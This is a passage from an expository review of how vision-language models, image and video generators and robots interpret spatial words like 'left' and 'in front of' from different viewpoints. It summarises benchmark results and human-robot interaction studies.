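For the plain question, they compared each model's answers with three ideal curves, one for each viewpoint. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 against the camera's curve, 50.9 against the object's and 51.3 against the woman's. Six of the nine models fitted the camera's curve best. The other three, all from the BLIP family, didn't clearly fit any.

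The camera's view is a reasonable default in English, and most of the students in Tversky and Hard's study also described a photograph from their own side. But the models mostly couldn't answer from another viewpoint when the question named one. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time from the camera's viewpoint, about 53% from the object's and 49% from the woman's, for an average of 60.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The other models were also close to chance from the object's and the woman's viewpoints.

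GPT-4o's camera score also varied by word. The model was right 91.7% of the time for "left" but only 58.6% for "in front of". The second figure may slightly understate its accuracy, because the test counted only the near side as "in front", and some English speakers mean the far side.

The team then put the plain question to GPT-4o in 109 languages. In Tamil, its answers were closer to the English convention (error 40.4) than to the rotated one reported for Tamil speakers (55.2). In Hausa, they were also closer to the English convention (41.0) than to the Hausa one (53.0). A Hausa speaker who says "in front of the ball" and means the far side could therefore be misunderstood. The researchers machine-translated the questions, so awkward wording may have affected the results in some languages.

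### Descriptions without a picture

A model that fails COMFORT may have misjudged which way the car faces, or it may have converted the direction wrongly. Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2025) removed the first problem in *FoREST* by using only text. For example, they told three language models that a cat is to the right of a dog and that the dog faces the camera, then asked where the cat is from the camera's perspective or from the dog's. The possible answers were left, right, front and back.

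In the 2,824 clear descriptions, the wording allows only one frame, often because it names one ("from the dog's perspective"), so the model only has to do the conversion. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when the target is outside the reference object. For the last column, the researchers added worked examples and had the model first write down the frame, direction and distance.

| Viewpoint of the description | Viewpoint of the question | Question alone | With examples and notes |
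|---|---|---|---|
| camera | camera | 79.7% | 97.9% |
| object | object | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| object | camera | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| camera | object | 46.9% | 48.9% |

In the first two rows, the model can answer by repeating the word in the description. In the last two, it has to convert between viewpoints, and its accuracy drops to less than half when it is given only the question. So conversion is difficult even when there is no picture to misread. The notes helped a good deal in one direction and hardly at all in the other, which suggests that knowing the frame is not enough. The gap was wider for Qwen2-72B, which scored 94.5% and 89.3% when the viewpoints matched and 35.2% and 28.7% when they didn't, compared with 25% for guessing.

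Most of the 1,528 ambiguous descriptions don't state the frame of reference, and the test accepts the answer that follows from either reading, so the more useful result is which reading each model used. For objects with a front, such as a cow, Qwen2 took the description from the camera's viewpoint 96.6% of the time when the question was about the camera's view, but took the same descriptions from the animal's viewpoint 90.6% of the time when the question was about the animal's view. This looks more like repeating the direction word from the description than preferring one frame.

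GPT-4o did much the same until the researchers added the examples and notes. It then interpreted 73.9% of the descriptions from the animal's viewpoint, even when the question was about the camera's. The additions changed its default reading although they contained no new information about what the speaker meant.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi also gave the descriptions to image generators. For clear descriptions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 placed the objects correctly in 59.8% of the pictures that contained both. The best system, which first used a language model to identify the frame and plan the layout, scored 65.2%. Scores for ambiguous descriptions were higher, up to 83.8%, but only because a picture could match either reading. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026), a newer test, found that generators fail most when the object's left is on the right of the picture.

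### Photographs and newer models

*ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has more than 5,700 multiple-choice questions about real photographs and rooms. One is, "If you stand at the bookshelf facing the window, where is the sofa?" The wording fixes the viewer's position and facing direction, so the model has to find the furniture and work out the sofa's direction from that viewpoint. Here the sofa is 2 units to the viewer's right and 1 unit forward, which is 63° to the right of straight ahead. The test labels this direction "front-right".

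GPT-4o scored 35.0% overall, and the best of the 11 models that hadn't trained for the test scored 43.2%, compared with 26.3% for guessing. The paper's abstract says models do better from the camera's viewpoint than from a person's, but its results average 33.2% for the camera and 35.7% for the person. The two groups of questions differ in more than viewpoint, so these averages are weak evidence about whether models default to the camera's viewpoint. COMFORT is better evidence because it kept the pictures the same and changed only the viewpoint.

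One of the camera tasks isolates a single step by asking only which way a person is facing relative to the camera. GPT-4o scored 19.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 13.0%, both below the 26.1% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest a consistent mistake, perhaps naming the direction from the wrong side.

Newer models still have the gap. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested several on OmniSpatial, another set of questions about pictures. It includes questions that use the viewpoint of the camera, a person or object in the picture, or an imagined observer.

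| Model | Camera | Person or object in the picture | Imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high setting) | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% |

Models have improved on some of these tasks. Xiao and colleagues ran two of the person tasks from ViewSpatial-Bench on GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored 77.2% at saying where things are from a person's viewpoint, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o in the original study. On the other task, saying which way a person is looking relative to their own body, the score rose only from 43.0% to 45.1%. The two teams may have set up the tests differently, and companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

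Xiao and colleagues also tested the second step directly by asking models to mark where a person is in a picture and draw arrows for that person's front, left and up. Qwen3.5-9B put the person in roughly the right place 91.6% of the time but got all three arrows within 30° only 4.4% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the weakness, because drawing arrows by giving coordinates is an unusual task and a smaller version of the same model was poor at both parts. Even so, the larger model was much better at finding people than at showing which way they faced.

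The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B to draw these arrows on a picture before answering, but only when the question called for another viewpoint. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.0% for people and objects in the picture, and from 44.6% to 55.7% for imagined observers. It fell from 80.2% to 74.3% for the camera's own view. The model relied only partly on the arrows. When the researchers turned them by 90°, so they pointed the wrong way, overall accuracy dropped from 58.0% to 54.1%.

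### Why models fall back on the camera

Models rely on the camera's view partly because it is the easiest to use. A model that can't judge which way a car faces, or can't convert directions between the car's view and the camera's, can still answer from positions in the picture.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 publicly available models a card with "81" printed on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey sees. The intended answer was "18", which is "81" turned upside down. Across 28 such cards, the models chose what the camera sees in 76% of their answers and the intended answer in 9%. Random guessing would pick the intended answer 25% of the time.

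In further tests, 24 of the models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but scored 26%, barely above chance, when they only had to rotate the characters. So most of them seem to have been able to recognise that another view existed but not to work it out. Difficulty with rotation can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B managed the rotation 50.5% of the time but gave the monkey's view only 33.9% of the time.

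Some of the models' errors may come from the question, though. The paper describes the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. A monkey there would see blank paper or mirror writing, not upside-down letters.

Other explanations concern training data, and the evidence for them is weaker. Zhang and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that image captions on the web mostly describe pictures as they appear on a screen, so the training data seldom includes other frames. Li and colleagues blame a shortage of training examples with three-dimensional information. To test this, they trained a small model on about 43,000 examples covering both camera and human viewpoints, and its score on their benchmark rose from 35.9% to 82.1%.

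That shows that training can fix much of the problem, at least on similar questions, but it doesn't show that missing examples caused the problem. The same training raised the score on a different benchmark's questions about relative direction only from 46.0% to 46.9%.

Explanations based on web data are easy to fit to any result. Zhang and colleagues use web pictures to explain why models prefer the camera's view, while Li and colleagues explain their models' slightly better results from a person's view by suggesting that web pictures may favour third-person viewpoints. A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same pictures, with captions from the camera's viewpoint for one copy and from the objects' viewpoints for the other.

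Some developers deliberately teach models the camera's frame. Under the labelling rules in *ZoomGain* (2026), "the person to the left of the sign" always means left as the viewer sees it, and working out the sign's own left is forbidden. But labels for body parts use the person's own left and right, so "right hand" always means the person's own right hand. If a woman faces the camera, a mug "to the left of" her and her left hand are therefore on opposite sides of the picture.

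These rules make labels consistent, which is useful for training. But a model trained on those labels will get few examples that use an object's own left to locate something else. The rules date from November 2026, so they can't explain what Zhang and colleagues found two years earlier, though older datasets may have followed similar rules.

### Rooms without a viewer

A photograph has a camera position from which to judge left and right, but a three-dimensional scan of a room may not. Software builds such a scan by combining many views, or readings from a laser sensor, into one cloud of points. *Direction-aware 3D Large Multimodal Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, points out that many models receive only this cloud but must still answer questions such as how many chairs are to the left of the table.

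If the table is round, the question of how many chairs are to its left has no answer. Someone standing at the door would count different chairs from someone standing at the window, and neither the scan nor the question gives the facing angle φ that the formula for "left" needs. This problem affects the viewer-centred frame but not the object-centred one, since a sofa would still have its own left.

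The researchers used a language model to sort the questions in existing tests, and it classified 46.7% of those in one test and 89.7% in another as depending on such directions. These figures are on the high side, because the sorting instructions treat "up against wall" as an answer that needs a direction. But even a much lower figure would mean that these tests score models on questions with no single correct answer.

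They supply the missing viewpoint by turning the scan to match one of the camera positions used to record it. This raised one model's score from 42.6 to 68.5 on a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, where a model that outlined every object perfectly would score 100. Elsewhere the paper gives the improved score as 55.4.

It isn't clear how much of either gain comes from making "left" meaningful. The researchers used the correct answer to pick a camera position that had the target in view, so the viewpoint also gave some information about the target's location. With a random camera position, the score fell back to 42.9. They argue that a model relying on that information would have dropped below its original score. But a model that had learned to favor objects straight ahead might also lose its advantage when the target could be anywhere.

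A robot usually knows where its own camera is, so it can interpret "left" from the camera's viewpoint. However, this gives the robot's left, which may differ from the speaker's.

### Answering in both frames

*AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer in two frames. When someone asks where the plant is, the model gives its position in the picture and then its position relative to the direction the sofa faces. If the reference object has no front, the model should give only the first answer.

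The training set has about 4,000 examples. GPT-4o drafted the first 500, and the researchers corrected them with other software and by hand. A partly trained model then produced the rest, which people checked. The corrections mattered because an example in GPT-4o's instructions was wrong. In it, a dog faces the observer and a cat is on the right of the picture. The example placed the cat on the dog's right, but the cat would be on the dog's left.

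Chen and colleagues use two measures to show the problem in ordinary models. The first is the share of answers to an ambiguous question that don't name a frame, which was 94.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and at least 99% for the other four models, including GPT-4o. The second is how often an answer that does name a frame is correct, but we can learn very little from it because so few answers name one. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 405 questions. If so, Gemma 3's score of 100% comes from one answer and GPT-4o's 66.7% from three. The paper doesn't report either measure for the trained models.

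It instead compares the trained models' answers with correct ones on 1,000 test examples, using GPT-4o to score the match from 1 to 10. The trained Qwen model scored 8.19 for the camera's frame and 6.25 for the object's. GPT-4o, given detailed instructions on the two frames, scored 7.34 and 5.91. Training therefore helped a fairly small model overtake a larger one, but both scored lower on the object's frame.

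The paper says its system "resolves" ambiguity. In its robot test, a simulated robot received instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa", with more than one plant to choose from. The trained model succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 57% for the same model without the training. When the sofa faced the robot, the trained model succeeded in all ten trials and the untrained one in none.

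But when the reference object had a front, like a sofa or chair, the researchers counted only the object's own right as correct. If they had counted the robot's right instead, the sofa results would probably have nearly reversed. The trained model also did worse than the untrained model when a wheelchair faced away from the robot, succeeding five times out of ten while the untrained model succeeded all ten times. The robot's right and the wheelchair's right are the same side in that position, so working out the wheelchair's frame could only introduce mistakes.

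Chen and colleagues' system makes ambiguity visible but, as they acknowledge, doesn't try to remove it from language. That is enough for a question like "where is the plant?", because the person asking can use whichever answer they need. But to follow an instruction like "water the plant to the right of the sofa", the robot has to choose one. The two answers also leave out a third possibility, that "right" means right from the viewpoint of a person standing somewhere other than beside the robot.

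A robot that must act can still use both answers. If they lead to the same plant, it can go ahead whichever frame the speaker meant, provided the speaker sees the room from roughly the same side as the robot. Otherwise, it can ask which of the two plants the speaker meant.

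## How image and video generators place things on the left or right

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a man who faces the viewer and holds chopsticks in his left hand and a spoon in the other. The chopsticks should appear on the right of the picture, because his left hand is on the viewer's right. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* opens with a generated picture that puts them on the left.

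The generator may have treated "left" as the left of the picture. Or it may have ignored the word and drawn the usual arrangement. Most people hold chopsticks in their right hand, which is on the left of the picture when they face the camera. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need prompts about things with no usual side. They also need to know whether the generator can draw the layout at all.

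### One layout, described twice

Researchers at Baidu and Peking University released FoR-T2I in August 2026 to test how image generators handle different frames of reference. Each of its 1,200 pairs of prompts describes one layout in two ways. For a dog facing the viewer, one prompt might put a ball on the right as the camera sees it, and the other might put it on the dog's own left. If a generator usually succeeds with prompts worded from the camera's view but fails with those worded from the object's, it can draw the layout, so the wording is the likely cause of the failure.

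The prompts have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 has one reference object and one target. Level 2 adds a second target, which both prompts place from the camera's view, so the object-centred prompt mixes two frames. Level 3 uses a chain of placements, such as a chair that stands on the dog's left and faces towards the dog's right, with a ball in front of the chair. The generator has to work out which way the chair faces before it can place the ball.

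Software checked whether each target was in the correct place and whether each reference object faced the correct direction. A picture counted as correct only if it passed both checks and had no missing or duplicate objects. The software agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time on a sample of 120 pairs.

| | Camera's view | Object's own sides |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, average of 22 models | 35.3% | 21.5% |
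| Level 2, average of 22 models | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| Level 3, average of 22 models | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| All levels, average of 22 models | 26.5% | 15.4% |
| All levels, GPT-Image-2 | 68.2% | 38.2% |
| All levels, Seedream 5.0 Pro | 64.1% | 44.3% |

All 22 models did worse with object-centred prompts than with camera-centred ones, and Seedream's 44.3% was the best object-centred score. The average fell from 26.5% to 15.4%, a drop of 11.1 percentage points. The "41.8% lower" in the paper's abstract is this drop as a share of the camera-centred score. Several weak models scored under 10% with either wording, so they had little room to fall. The eight closed-source models, which were mostly stronger, averaged 50.6% with camera-centred prompts and 29.1% with object-centred ones.

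Scores are low even with camera wording, largely because generators struggle to turn an object the way the prompt asks. They turned it correctly only 35.7% of the time with camera wording and 34.3% with object wording. This small difference explains little of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Placement accuracy explains more, falling from 55.1% with camera wording to 31.8% with object wording.

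At level 3, errors also seem to compound. The closed-source models averaged 38.7% on object-centred prompts at level 1. If level 3 required two such steps, each with the same chance of success, they would score 0.387², or 15.0%, but they scored 10.5%. The same calculation for camera wording gives 37.5%, which is closer to the actual score of 33.7%.

### Which prompts fail

The clearest evidence comes from sorting the left and right prompts by where the object's own left or right side appears in the picture. These scores measure only where the generator places the target.

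| Where the object's own side falls | Camera wording | Object wording |
|---|---|---|
| On the same side of the picture | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| In another direction, such as nearer the camera | 59.6% | 40.1% |
| On the opposite side of the picture | 68.5% | 18.8% |

If a dog faces away from the camera, its left is also the picture's left, so a generator can get the placement right without distinguishing the two. If the dog faces the viewer, its left is the picture's right. Generators could draw that layout when the prompt described it from the camera's view, but their accuracy fell to 18.8% when the prompt used the object's own left and right, far below the 50% expected from choosing a side at random.

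Among pictures where the object's left and right were opposite to the picture's and the software found all the objects, 74.1% had the target on the side of the picture that matched the word in the prompt. So the generators mostly used the picture's left and right even when the prompt specified the object's. Habits like right-handedness can't explain this, because the test combined many different objects and layouts.

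The 18.8% score may be slightly too low. If a generator mistakenly draws the dog facing away but correctly puts the ball on the dog's own left, the ball appears on the left of the picture, and the software marks the placement wrong. This is probably uncommon, because generators tend to draw things facing the viewer.

*GenSpace* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that tendency in an earlier test. Its object-centred prompts didn't say which way the reference object faced, so a generator could put a ball on a car's left by drawing the car from behind and the ball on the left of the picture. GPT-4o seldom did this. It scored 94.6 out of 100 from the camera's perspective but only 21.2 from the object's, and often swapped left and right. The software's scores matched people's judgements on only 73% of the object-centred pictures, but scoring errors are unlikely to account for such a large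 gap.

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often confused the "left view" of an object with its "right view". It did better when the prompt specified which way the object should face in the picture. A view of a fox's left side shows it facing left, so "a fox facing left" describes the same picture, and the generator is more likely to follow that wording.

Both tests state the frame, so they measure whether a generator follows it, not which frame it uses when the prompt doesn't state one. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) discusses an example from Levelt that leaves the frame out, "a house with a tree to the left of it". If the picture shows the front of the house, the tree could go on either side. Generators that use the picture's left even when told otherwise will probably use it here too. Many users will want that, but getting the tree where they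 wanted it doesn't show that the generator would also follow "on the house's own left".

### Rewriting the prompt

Generators follow the picture's left and right more reliably than those of a person in it, so a language model can first rewrite the prompt in terms of the picture. If the man faces the viewer, "chopsticks in his left hand" becomes "chopsticks in the hand on the right side of the picture". But the language model may convert the direction wrongly or change which way the man faces, and the generator can't detect either mistake from the new prompt.

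FoR-T2I therefore adds a visual check. It draws one picture from the original prompt and one from each of several rewrites. A vision-language model compares each new picture with the original picture, using a checklist based on the original prompt. The checklist covers the objects, the direction the reference object faces and the target's position. The system accepts a new picture only if the target's position has improved, no object has gone missing and the reference object still faces the right way. If no rewrite passes, it keeps the original picture.

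On 120 object-centred prompts, each given to three generators, rewriting with the check raised accuracy from 25.0% to 29.2%. Rewriting without the check reached 28.0%. These percentages match 90, 105 and 101 correct pictures out of 360, so the check added only four, which could easily be luck. The check may matter more for complicated prompts. At level 3, rewriting alone lowered accuracy from 13.3% to 10.8%, while rewriting with the check raised it to 15.0%, but these differences are also only a few pictures. The same vision-language model approved the rewrites and helped to score the results, so any consistent error it makes could make the method look better than it is.

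A rewrite can also make a wrong reading permanent. For example, a user might write "a ball to the left of the dog", meaning the dog's own left, and the language model might change this to "a ball on the left side of the picture". The new prompt is clear, and the generator follows it. If the checklist is based on the same misreading, the picture also passes the check. As with stored names and dates, the mistake is hard to trace unless the system keeps the user's original words.

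Another approach is to correct the picture after the generator has drawn it. *FoR-SALE* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) uses software to find each object, estimate its depth and sort its facing direction into one of eight categories. A language model then converts the prompt to the camera's view using 32 rules, one for each combination of facing direction and "left", "right", "front" or "back". For example, if a chair faces the left of the picture, its own left is the side nearest the camera, so "on the chair's left" becomes "in front of the chair". If the picture doesn't match the converted prompt, the system moves, turns or redraws objects.

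This has the advantage of using the direction the chair actually faces in the picture, which may differ from the direction given in the prompt. One round of corrections improved accuracy by up to 7.0 percentage points and three rounds by up to 13.1. The software that guides the corrections also helps score the results, so its mistakes could go undetected, although its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 200 pictures.

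### "Raise her left arm"

When someone edits a picture, the people in it already face a particular direction. If a woman faces the camera, "raise her left arm" should raise the arm on the right side of the picture.

Some developers write this convention into their data. *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) requires "left hand" and "right hand" in edit instructions to mean the subject's own. The labelling rules in *ZoomGain* have the same requirement, and forbid both terms when the picture doesn't clearly show which way the person faces. The label must then identify the hand by what it holds, or with a phrase such as "the hand on the left side of the image".

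Little published evidence shows how often editing models raise the wrong arm. The closest comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked models to add an object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. GPT-4o scored 88.5 when the direction was from the camera's perspective and 33.6 when it was from the object's. InstructPix2Pix, an older model, scored 55.7 and 43.4 respectively. Across the seven models in their results, those that did better from the camera's perspective tended to do worse from the object's. This may be because better models follow the picture's left more consistently, even when the instruction means the object's left.

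Even a model that converts directions correctly can raise the wrong arm in a mirrored selfie. If a woman uploads one and asks the model to "raise my left arm", the model raises the arm on the right of the picture, where the left arm of someone facing the camera normally appears. Mirroring has swapped the sides, so the model raises her right arm.

### What "left" can mean in a video

In a video, both the camera and the people in front of it can move. A camera that pans left turns to its left on the spot, while one that trucks left slides to its left without turning. The table shows what a viewer sees in each case, and what the viewer sees when a man facing the camera moves instead.

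| Instruction | The man on screen | The background on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pans left | slides right | slides right at about the same speed |
| Camera trucks left | slides right | slides right, more slowly if it is farther away |
| Man steps to his own left | moves right | stays still |
| Man steps to screen left | moves left | stays still |

Pans and trucks can look almost identical. The derivation in Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Left Is Right?*, gives the sideways speed of a still object on screen:

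pan: ω(1 + x²)

truck: v / Z

ω is how fast the camera turns, in radians per second, v is how fast it slides, Z is how far away the object is, and x is the object's distance from the middle of the picture. Both x and the speeds on screen are in units of the lens's focal length. Suppose the camera slides at 1 metre per second past a tree 10 metres away. In the middle of the picture, the tree moves at 0.1. A camera turning at 0.1 radians per second, about 6° per second, gives the tree the same speed. A post 2 metres away makes it possible to tell sliding from turning, because it moves at 0.5 when the camera slides but at 0.1 when it turns.

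The terms for camera movement can also be ambiguous. *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (2026) notes that people now direct video generators with film terms such as "a slow pan". But in the 3D viewer described in *VIA* (2026), "pan" means sliding the camera without turning it, which a film crew would call a truck. "Left" and "right" can also be confused, because the scene slides right when the camera goes left, and someone may describe the scene's movement instead of the camera's. *CamChoreo* (2026), a set of labelled videos, rules this out by always naming the direction in which the camera itself moves or turns.

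### Can models tell which way the camera moved?

Video generators learn what "pan left" means from captioned videos, and some developers use software to describe the camera's movement in the captions. If the software mislabels left as right, or a pan (turning the camera) as a truck (moving it sideways), the generator learns the same mistake.

People find it hard to label camera movements without training. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2025) had about 100 people do this for the CameraBench test, described in *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video*. Those with film experience were more than 15 percentage points more accurate than those without, and training improved both groups by 10 to 15 points. Some disagreements came from the frame of reference. When a camera points straight at the ground and moves forward, most people say it is moving down. Lin and colleagues therefore asked separately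 about movement relative to the ground and relative to the camera. They also criticise an earlier dataset for putting pans and trucks in the same category, which would prevent a model from learning the difference.

In 2025, GPT-4o correctly answered 58.1% of CameraBench's questions about the direction of movement, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models vary widely. On a set of questions that Cheng and colleagues combined from CameraBench and two other tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.8% for pans and 80.5% for trucks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.3% and 56.0%. The 48 people in the study, who included professional film-makers, scored 70.4% and 80.0%. The best models can therefore label these movements about as well as people, but a developer who chooses a weaker one may add many wrong captions.

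### Do video generators obey?

*DreamTour* (Sastry, Karumuri and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five video models could produce a camera movement, rather than recognise one. For each of 24 starting pictures, it asked for one video with the camera moving left and another with it moving right. Wan 2.2 followed both requests for 87.5% of the pictures, while SANA-Video 2.0 and CogVideoX 1.5 did not follow both for any picture.

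Asking for both directions matters because some models drift one way whatever the request. With no camera instruction, SANA-Video's picture still slid by an average of 30.5 pixels. Mirroring the starting picture reversed the drift only 4.2% of the time, so the drift seems to come from the model and not the scene. If a test asked only for the direction in which a model already drifts, the model would appear to follow the instruction. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) may have this weakness, since the basic movements its published code supports include pan right and truck left but not their opposites.

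The other two models in Sastry and colleagues' test, SANA-WM and Lyra 2.0, followed both requests every time. They receive the camera's path as coordinates, so they don't have to interpret "left", but a person or another program has to decide which way the path goes. Coordinates also don't guarantee the right distance. SANA-WM travelled 2.2 times as far along one path as along its mirror image.

Wan 2.2's 87.5% score probably overstates how well it follows camera directions. In a larger test with eight kinds of camera movement, its direction was off by an average of 93.8° when it had only a text prompt, and random directions would be off by about 90°. The smaller test tracked how the picture slid across the screen, so a model that panned when it should have trucked could still pass. The larger test reconstructed the camera's path. It also included movements other than left and right, which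 may have been harder.

Sastry and colleagues reduced the 93.8° error to 32.4° without retraining the model. Their software extends the starting picture beyond its edges, estimates how far away everything is, and draws rough views of what the camera should see along its path. It then steers the early stages of video generation towards those views. Like prompt rewriting, this converts the direction into positions in the picture before the generator acts on it. Training a model specifically for camera control can also help. *OmniCamera* (2026) reports that its own system, built for this purpose, scored 92.4% for following camera movements described in text, compared with 19.3% for AnimateDiff, an older general-purpose generator.

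There is less evidence about people and objects moving within a video. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise an object's direction, and its questions specify "from the viewer's perspective". This wording avoids the ambiguity, but the test doesn't show how a generator would interpret "he steps to his left".

A prompt writer can keep a person's movement distinct from the camera's by describing each in its own sentence. *SIFT* (2026) does this in its training prompts, where the second sentence describes the camera. For example, "The man steps towards the right edge of the picture. The camera stays still" makes clear that "right" means the picture's right and that the man should move, not the camera. If the camera moved right at the same speed as the man, he would stay in the same place in the picture while the background slid left.

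## How robots turn a spoken direction into a movement

A robot that hears "move the cup to the left" has to turn the sentence into a position for its hand. It recognises the words, finds the cup with its camera, selects a frame of reference, calculates where the cup should go and moves its arm. Sandamirskaya et al. (2010) divide the task of describing where an apple is relative to a laptop into much the same steps. Most of the steps depend on things a robot can measure, but selecting the frame doesn't, because a picture of the table can't show whose left the speaker meant.

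### One cup, two destinations

Suppose the person and the robot are at the table again, the person facing north and the robot facing south. A cup has no front, so "left" can mean the person's left or the robot's. The instruction doesn't give a distance either, so suppose the robot moves things 20 centimetres by default.

The robot uses three sets of coordinates. It measures camera coordinates from the lens and arm coordinates from the centre of its body. It measures map coordinates from the middle of the table, in centimetres east and then north. The robot's body is 100 centimetres north of the middle of the table, and its camera is 20 centimetres in front of the body's centre.

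The camera detects the cup 70 centimetres ahead and 10 centimetres to the right. Adding the camera's 20-centimetre forward offset puts the cup 90 centimetres ahead of the body and still 10 to the right. The robot faces south, so its right is west, and the cup is at (−10, 10) on the map. The robot then puts a facing angle into the formula for "left".

| | Using the robot's left (270°) | Using the person's left (90°) |
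|---|---|---|
| Direction on the map | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west |
| New position on the map | (10, 10) | (−30, 10) |
| Where the arm must reach | 90 cm ahead, 10 cm to the left | 90 cm ahead, 30 cm to the right |

Every conversion in the table is correct, but if the person meant their own left and the robot used its own, the cup ends up 40 centimetres from where the person wanted it. A more accurate camera or arm would not fix this error. If the robot uses the same facing angle to check that the cup has moved left, the check will pass even though the cup is in the wrong place.

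### A viewpoint built into the program

The designers of some robots chose the frame of reference in advance. In *From Communicative Strategies to Cognitive Modelling*, Fischer and Moratz describe a robot from about 2001, nicknamed Giraffe, that had separate programs for language, spatial terms, sensing and movement.

When a user typed "go to the left cube" in German, the language program analysed the sentence and the camera software mapped the cubes on the floor. The spatial program found the middle of the group, drew a line to it from the robot and looked for a cube to the left of that line. Because the line started at the robot, "left" always meant the robot's left. If the line had started at a user on the far side of the cubes, the same calculation would have chosen a cube on the opposite side of the group.

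### What people say to robots

This design suited the people who tried it. Fischer and Moratz had 15 people type 603 instructions to Giraffe, which either moved or displayed the word "error". The users consistently took the robot's viewpoint.

Only about half of the participants, mostly computer scientists, consistently named the goal, as in "drive up to the right cube", which was the only kind of instruction Giraffe could follow. The rest began with movements, such as "turn to the right", and when those failed they tried simpler ones, down to "engine on". The movement instructions are weak evidence about whose left people would mean when saying where a cup is, because "turn to the right" almost always means the right of whoever is turning.

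In a larger study published in 2006, Reinhard Moratz and Thora Tenbrink had people direct a robot to one of several cardboard boxes. Tenbrink reports in *Methods for analyzing natural discourse* that they collected 1,087 written and 778 spoken instructions. Here too, people typically took the robot's viewpoint but seldom said so. In a related web study with drawings, English speakers almost never stated a viewpoint.

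At first, the robot could only reply "I don't understand", and people who typed their instructions succeeded in 64% of tasks, after an average of four attempts. When the robot could say whether a word, the grammar or the spatial description had caused the problem, they succeeded in 95%, after an average of two. But this feedback doesn't help when the robot uses the wrong viewpoint, because it has processed every word without detecting a problem.

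People also kept using phrases that had worked before. A robot that responds correctly only when people say "left" to mean the robot's left may therefore teach them to speak that way, which makes it hard to tell which perspective they would have preferred.

*Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation* (Li, Scalise and colleagues, 2016) measured how well such instructions work. The researchers collected 1,400 written instructions for picking out one of 15 coloured blocks on a table. The writers saw their partner as a silhouette on the far side of the table, which the researchers described to some as a person and to others as a robot. Ten other people then tried to follow each instruction by clicking on a block.

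| Viewpoint | Share of instructions | Correct block | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed ("closest to you") | 42.1% | 80.2% | 11.4 seconds |
| Needed but not stated | 32.4% | 61.9% | 17.8 seconds |
| Partner's, stated | 24.2% | 66.2% | 16.9 seconds |

Only 15 of the 1,400 instructions stated the writer's own viewpoint. Stating the partner's viewpoint made no reliable difference to accuracy, but avoiding words like "left" and "right" was associated with far fewer mistakes. However, the writers chose their own wording, and may have used phrases like "closest to you" mainly when the block was easy to describe. The people clicking also saw the table from the writer's side, so they had to convert "your left", which a partner sitting opposite wouldn't need to do.

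The writers stated the partner's viewpoint in 28.1% of instructions for a person and 20.6% of those for a robot. These figures exclude any instructions that used the partner's viewpoint without stating it, so they don't show that few people use a robot's viewpoint. *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, by contrast, found that speakers chose viewpoints in the same way for imagined people and imagined robots, and changed their choice depending on which side had the harder task.

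Some systems have no viewpoint for people to take. Tenbrink points out in *Situated interaction with a smart environment* that a smart building, unlike a robot, isn't in any one place. Someone who asks it to switch on "the lamp on the left" can't mean the building's left.

### Robots that take a person's viewpoint

Other researchers have designed robots to reason from the person's position. *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) first describes a study of astronauts working together. Li and colleagues report that 25% of the 4,000 remarks in that study involved taking a viewpoint. Trafton and colleagues then built a robot system around Polyscheme, a program designed to reason about a scene from more than one position.

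*Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human–Robot Interaction* (Liu, Xiao and Chen, 2022) places this system at the simpler of two levels of perspective-taking, which is working out whether someone can see an object. That helps when a box hides one of two cups from the person, but not when the person can see both and asks for "the cup on the left".

*Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), a companion paper from the same group, reports that when a robot was unsure what people meant, they preferred it either to ask or to take their viewpoint. This is compatible with the studies in which people took the robot's viewpoint, because those studies measured what people said rather than what they wanted an unsure robot to do. People may try to speak from the robot's viewpoint and still want it to consider theirs when their meaning is unclear. A designer should therefore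 consider both kinds of study when choosing a default.

### Robots that had to agree on a viewpoint

In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) had robots invent their own words for directions. Two Sony robot dogs watched a person push a ball across the floor, and one then used these words to describe the movement to the other. Software agents took turns controlling the two robots. The agents became more likely to use words that had worked and less likely to use words that had failed.

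A round succeeded if the hearer knew the words and could give them a meaning that was true of the current movement and distinguished it from earlier ones. The table shows how often rounds succeeded after the agents had time to learn.

| What the robots could do | Successful rounds |
|---|---|
| Both used the same camera | 90% |
| Each used its own camera and ignored the other's viewpoint | under 10% |
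| Each used its own camera and considered both viewpoints | 90% |

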